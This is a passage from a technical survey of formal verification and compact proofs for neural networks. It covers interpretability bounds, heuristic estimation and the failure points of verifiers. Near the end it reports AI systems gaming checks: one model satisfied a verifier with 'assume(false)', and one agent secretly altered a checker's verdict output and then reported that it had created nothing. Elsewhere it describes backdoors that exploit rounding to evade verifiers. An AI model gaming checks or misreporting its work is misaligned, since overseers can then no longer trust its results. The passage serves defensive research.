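Even a good explanation leaves small errors that seem to follow no pattern. In the Max-of-K models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is close to the simple pattern, but measuring how close requires multiplying the matrices, which Gross and colleagues wanted to avoid in their shortest proofs. They therefore tried simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the resulting bound on accuracy guaranteed nothing. By one measure, the true error was about 1.8 and the bound was about 97.

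For example, suppose 64 errors of size 0.1 have random signs. They typically add up to about 0.8, because most of them cancel. A proof that has no information about the signs must allow for 6.4, or 8 times as much. If this happens at three multiplications in a row, the bound can be about 8³, or 512, times too large. The Lipschitz bound for stacked blocks becomes far too large for a similar reason.

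One could rule out the worst case by explaining why the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this. The errors are what remains after the explanation of the model has accounted for the pattern.

### Using the bound to compare explanations

The Max-of-K models have no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to one. Their models add two numbers modulo 59, like a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but could confirm the description only by running every input. Yip and colleagues noticed that the neurons act like thin rectangles under a curve, so that their sum approximates an integral:

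∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency the model uses, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the right answer. A standard calculation limits how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area, without running all 3,481 inputs. But the result is modest. It bounds the error in the MLP's output rather than the model's accuracy, and Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if the error is smaller than the integral itself.

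Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had given different accounts of how such networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third, which combines observations from both, and wrote a verifier that works as follows:

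1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Bound how much the real network's logits can reduce this margin.
4. Count the inputs on which some margin must remain.

The verifier's result is a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so only a few inputs pass the last step.

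The explanation saves time because it implies that the idealised network treats every pair in the same way, so a single run gives the margin for all 14,400. The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, but proved nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average lower bound on accuracy was 91.7 percent.

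A verifier based on one of the earlier accounts, the coset explanation, gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. Interventions on the networks had seemed to support this explanation. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, the results again seemed to support it. In this case, a proof was a stricter test than the interventions. A bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation, though. The coset explanation describes individual neurons correctly, and the verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

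### Towards larger models

In all this work, people had to devise the proof strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a surrogate that describes the activations at many layers with a single list of features. As with the bound for stacked blocks, each layer adds error. Part of this error arises because several features act on the same neuron, and a ReLU neuron's response to two features together isn't the sum of its responses to each.

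To reduce this error, the researchers trained crosscoders for a model with 33 million weights so that a single feature dominates each neuron on each token. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30 percent of the total feature strength at a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92 percent with a 25 percent larger reconstruction error. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but are still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

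Another option is to fine-tune the network to fit its explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper on this by Jaburi and colleagues. If this works, the proof would rely less on worst-case ablation, but it would apply to the fine-tuned network rather than the original, as with Somani's calibrated model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising standard for judging explanations and describe scaling them to much larger models as an open problem.

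*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims more narrowly to extend a finding about one input to a small region around it. Its bounds on how attention can change are close to tight, since a search for harmful changes found some that matched them. But the paper bounds each attention head separately and leaves tighter joint bounds to future work.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-K, argues in the post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC points out that proving the *absence* of a pattern is often extremely hard, even in mathematics. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we will estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, but proving this seemed out of reach when ARC wrote the post.

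ARC therefore proposes heuristic arguments, which assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Suppose a model fails only when two features are active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand. Without further information, a proof can only show that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, since the features might always occur together. A heuristic argument treats them as independent, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then discovers that they usually occur together, the estimate has to rise.

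For one of the Max-of-K models, ARC produced a heuristic argument that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

ARC also scores such arguments by counting, in bits, how many free choices an explanation makes and how surprising the behaviour still is once we accept it. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the total is 256 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate lowers the total to about 107 bits, because we would then expect "true" three quarters of the time, but this doesn't amount to a proof. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. It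 takes 23 bits to state, leaves no surprise, and amounts to a proof.

### Results on random networks

The most developed estimates so far are for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole layer, the method also tracks how the neurons' values vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

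On networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower, and with eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling.

The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of events too rare to turn up in a sample. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30 percent. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that this matters for safety because a failure too rare to appear in tests may become much more common when circumstances change.

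ARC's methods still break down as networks get deeper, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which invites others to improve on them. The contest moved from 8-layer to 32-layer networks in June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). These networks are random, though, and the AIcrowd contest page describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

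Training puts structure into the weights, so treating them as random no longer works. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes ARC's plan to monitor training, detect structure as it appears and pass it to the estimator as advice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the organisation, names two bets behind the plan. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which Christiano thinks is less than 50 percent likely. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

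### What an estimate can miss

Even a good estimation method doesn't give a guarantee. In the example of the two features, the estimate of "one in a million" could be too low by a factor of a thousand if the features are connected, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. The bound of "at most one in a thousand" holds whether or not they are connected. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do prove that their method is accurate, but only on average over random weights, for networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, so the theorem doesn't cover a particular trained network.

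Researchers can check an estimate against samples only when the event is common, but ARC most wants estimates for very rare failures. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* urged ARC to put more work into validating the assumptions behind its estimates, and ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda in years.

Someone might also have deliberately hidden a connection, for instance by training a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that estimates for trained or deliberately manipulated networks will require access to the training process or to the way someone chose the weights. An outside auditor with only the finished weights could still check a compact proof, but might have no sound basis for an estimate.

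## What must still be trusted when every check passes?

Suppose every link between a model's weights and an explanation has passed its check. A reader still relies on everything the checks took for granted. Verification researchers call this the trusted base. In a fully checked pipeline, it has at least these parts:

| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | rounding in the running model doesn't change an answer that a proof with exact numbers covers |
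| Solver | when the solver finds no disagreement, none exists |
| Encoder | the conditions given to the solver describe the real network |
| Specification | the relation, domain and tolerance express what the reader wants to know |
| Identity | people use the same weights, software and prompt format that the checks covered |
| Selection | the artifact passed because it is right, not because a search found a hole in the checker |

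Researchers have documented failures in most of these parts, though mainly in small image classifiers and program verification rather than in interpretability.

### Rounded numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so the order of a sum can change its result:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

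With exact numbers, both equal 1. A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when the margin is tiny too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases using MIPVerify, a tool meant to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to an image. Their attack has three steps:

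1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the classifier robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the altered image with the smallest margin.
3. Change its pixels at random, by less than a millionth each time, until the real classifier picks another class.

They tried this on 64 images, with five ways of running the same network in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had verified as safe. The attack overcame margins of up to about 0.0003.

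CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, couldn't prove robustness for any of the darkened images Jia and Rinard tried, so it produced no false guarantees there. But they got a false guarantee from CROWN too when they designed the network themselves, using a neuron that stays just below its threshold in exact arithmetic but can cross it because of rounding.

Proving robustness for a slightly larger region protects against rounding error only if someone has also bounded that error. Another option is to restrict every activation to a multiple of s₀ and every weight to a multiple of s₁, so that every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error stays below half that step, the computer can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. For example, if the step is 0.01 and the computed value is 0.373, the exact sum must be 0.37.

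Someone can also exploit rounding to hide a backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the number format and can switch on a backdoor that makes the classifier answer wrongly. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent with 32-bit numbers. Another version reacted to the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11 percent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it received them in batches of ten.

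Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, and all of them missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. They also missed the hardest backdoor based on the order of addition, although none of the eight test environments triggered that one. A verifier can be right about the network in exact arithmetic and still miss these backdoors, because the network computes a different function when it runs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor, but an auditor can't assume that every developer is honest.

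Szász and colleagues expect reliable verification to require a fixed environment and a verifier that performs operations in the same order as the deployed network. Later in 2025, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* still described verifiers as assuming an ideal mathematical implementation.

For Somani's quote circuit, rounding is probably harmless on the listed prompts. The exact version's logits differed from PyTorch's by at most about one hundred-millionth, while the proved choices hold even if every channel of the final stream shifts by 0.015. But this comparison is a measurement, and it depends on the number format. When Somani merged the normalisation layers into the weights, the original and merged models were mathematically equivalent, but in a 16-bit format they at first seemed to differ substantially. In a 32-bit format, after a more precise merge, their logits differed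 by at most 0.00007. A service that runs the model in 16 bits would need its own comparison.

### Solvers and encoders that get it wrong

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" gives the user no input to test. The annual competition for neural network verifiers therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a correct one.

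*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong answers or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools on the main benchmarks: 55 for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. Some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another, so the organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. With that tolerance, five tools had such errors, and SobolBox had 437. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues used to certify their circuits, had none under either scoring rule.

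A clean record in the competition is limited evidence, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, they count the answer as correct. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify selected points in ways that the usual searches for errors tend to miss, which produced 206 hidden counterexamples.

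The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false claims about one network in at least one of their modes. Both tools relied on the same library, which treated two settings of an averaging layer as always equal. In this network the settings differed, so the tools analyzed a different network from the one they were given. Zhou and colleagues reported the error and the developers fixed it, but a similar undiscovered bug could invalidate a circuit certificate.

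One way to rely less on a verifier is to have it deliver a proof for a small separate checker, as in proof-carrying code. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, explain the method with a network of two ReLU units in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁)

b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂)

The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Each unit is either off (returning 0) or on (returning its input). To refute the claim, one of three cases would have to be possible:

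- **First unit off.** This requires b₁ ≤ 0, but b₁ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **First on, second off.** Then y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- **Both on.** Then b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2, but a unit that is on needs an input of at least 0.

All three cases are impossible, which proves the claim. When a contradiction depends on several equations, the verifier records a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers for adding those equations. The checker can then verify the proof without having to search for one. It confirms that the cases cover both states of every unit they split on, adds the equations using the recorded multipliers, and compares the results with the bounds.

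Isac and colleagues added proof recording to the verifier Marabou and tested it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou reported 113 properties as proved, with proofs containing more than 1.46 million cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding. An SMT solver, cvc5, then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty proofs. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to the running time. However, the proofs don't cover how Marabou simplified each problem before it began recording.

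Many verifiers handle large networks by first replacing them with simpler "abstract" ones. To extend the method to these verifiers, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose two proofs, one about the abstract network and one that the abstraction is valid for the original. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that users must then trust the proof checker, and suggests writing it in a language in which it can be verified too. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs.

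Even small checkers contain mistakes. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for several kinds of solver. The project found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from solvers including Z3, and defects in three existing proof checkers. Another solver produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp's checkers for SMT proofs therefore certify an answer only if every assumption the proof depends on appears in the original problem.

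The code around a checker must also be trusted. Philipp deliberately introduced 18 errors into a program that reads solver problems, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them. One error made the program confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal". In another experiment, an altered checker still passed verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof.

### True but uninformative theorems

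A solver can't determine whether a specification expresses what people want to know. In the extreme case, the specification mistakenly excludes every input. If it requires x to be above 5 and below 3, no input qualifies, so the solver will find no disagreement between any two programs. Philipp's agents once made a similar mistake when they ran a comparison that examined no files because the file names were wrong.

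A domain can also be much smaller than it looks. Somani's pilot dataset had 128 rows but only 16 different templates, and the circuits were right on every row. If the rows had been 128 independent prompts, this result would have put the failure rate below about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but 16 independent prompts put it only below about 17 percent. Counting the distinct rows would have exposed the problem. Somani's later records list the templates, the positions of the opening quotes and the lengths of the prompts.

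Restricting the output to two tokens can also hide a third token that the model ranks above both, and it makes success easier because random guessing is right half the time. A report could state how often the model's top choice among *all* tokens is one of the two quotes, to show how much the restriction hides.

People can test how informative a specification is by submitting wrong explanations to the same check. If a program that always answers "double" passes, the domain contains no prompts that need a single quote.

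Philipp prevents the agents that write code from changing the specifications it must satisfy, so that they can't make their task easier. But this also preserves any mistakes in the specifications. One specification failed four of its six reviews before Philipp froze it, although the agents' validator had reported full success every time.

### Is it the same model?

A certificate applies to a particular set of weights, which a SHA-256 hash can identify. Nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes show that two weight files are identical. They don't show that the check was sound, or that an online service uses that file. Someone who can only send prompts can't compute the hash, so they have to trust the operator.

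The same weights can still produce different behavior. A different tokenizer might split `("` into two tokens, so a program that looks for the single token would never find it. Chat services often insert instructions before the user's text, and a prompt on Somani's list would then no longer reach the model in the form that the proof covers. The backdoor that reacts to batch size requires no change to the weights.

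A useful certificate must therefore also identify the software, number format, tokenizer and full prompt format. Somani records hashes of the prompts and the tokenizer's vocabulary, along with the identities of the two answer tokens. Philipp attaches a list of everything an artifact still depends on, but no outside party yet signs these lists or ties them to a particular program file.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes their hash. The old explanation may still be right, but the certificate no longer supports it. Hashing each component separately could save some of the work of recertifying. If fine-tuning left every component of Somani's three-edge circuit unchanged, the proof about the circuit would still hold. But whether the circuit agrees with the full model would need to be tested again, because the rest of the model would have changed.

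### Searching for something that passes

A search can safely try any number of artifacts against a checker that covers the whole domain, but only if the checker is correct. If the checker wrongly accepts one faulty artifact in 10,000, and only one artifact in a million is correct, then about 100 faulty artifacts per million pass along with the correct one. An artifact that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being correct. A search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next may find the checker's mistakes even more often.

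This can happen without any intention to cheat, but AI systems have also bypassed checks. Philipp cites a project in which a model learned to satisfy a program verifier by adding `assume(false)`, a false assumption from which anything follows. When Philipp asked AI agents to attack the new system, most attempts ended because the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop. However, one agent had already altered the function that prints the verdict, and it stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

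Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects. The verified checker rejected all five false proofs on the list, but the surrounding controls missed 14 of 17 defects in specifications, proofs, tests and output code. After repairs they caught all 17, but the same list had guided the repairs, so new defects might still get through.

Fresh tests are one remedy, as in Somani's circuit search, but a test set stays fresh only until its results influence the next version. In the verifier competition, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. SoundnessBench mixes its impossible problems with ordinary ones, so developers can't assume that every claim is false. Fresh tests on the deployed software can also expose rounding and encoding errors, though they easily miss rare failures.

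Another remedy is independent re-checking. If a second checker also accepts one faulty artifact in 10,000, and errs independently of the first, a million candidates would leave an average of 0.01 faulty survivors. An artifact that passed both would be correct about 99 percent of the time. But if both checkers use the same faulty library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

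For most kinds of proof, Philipp had two separate groups of agents each write a checker, using different tools, but the second group read the first group's specifications and could have copied a misunderstanding. Another agent reran every check from a clean start. One reviewer still found a problem that the agents' own tests had missed. Two of the programs read a specially written symbol differently, which let a false claim pass both validation and certification.
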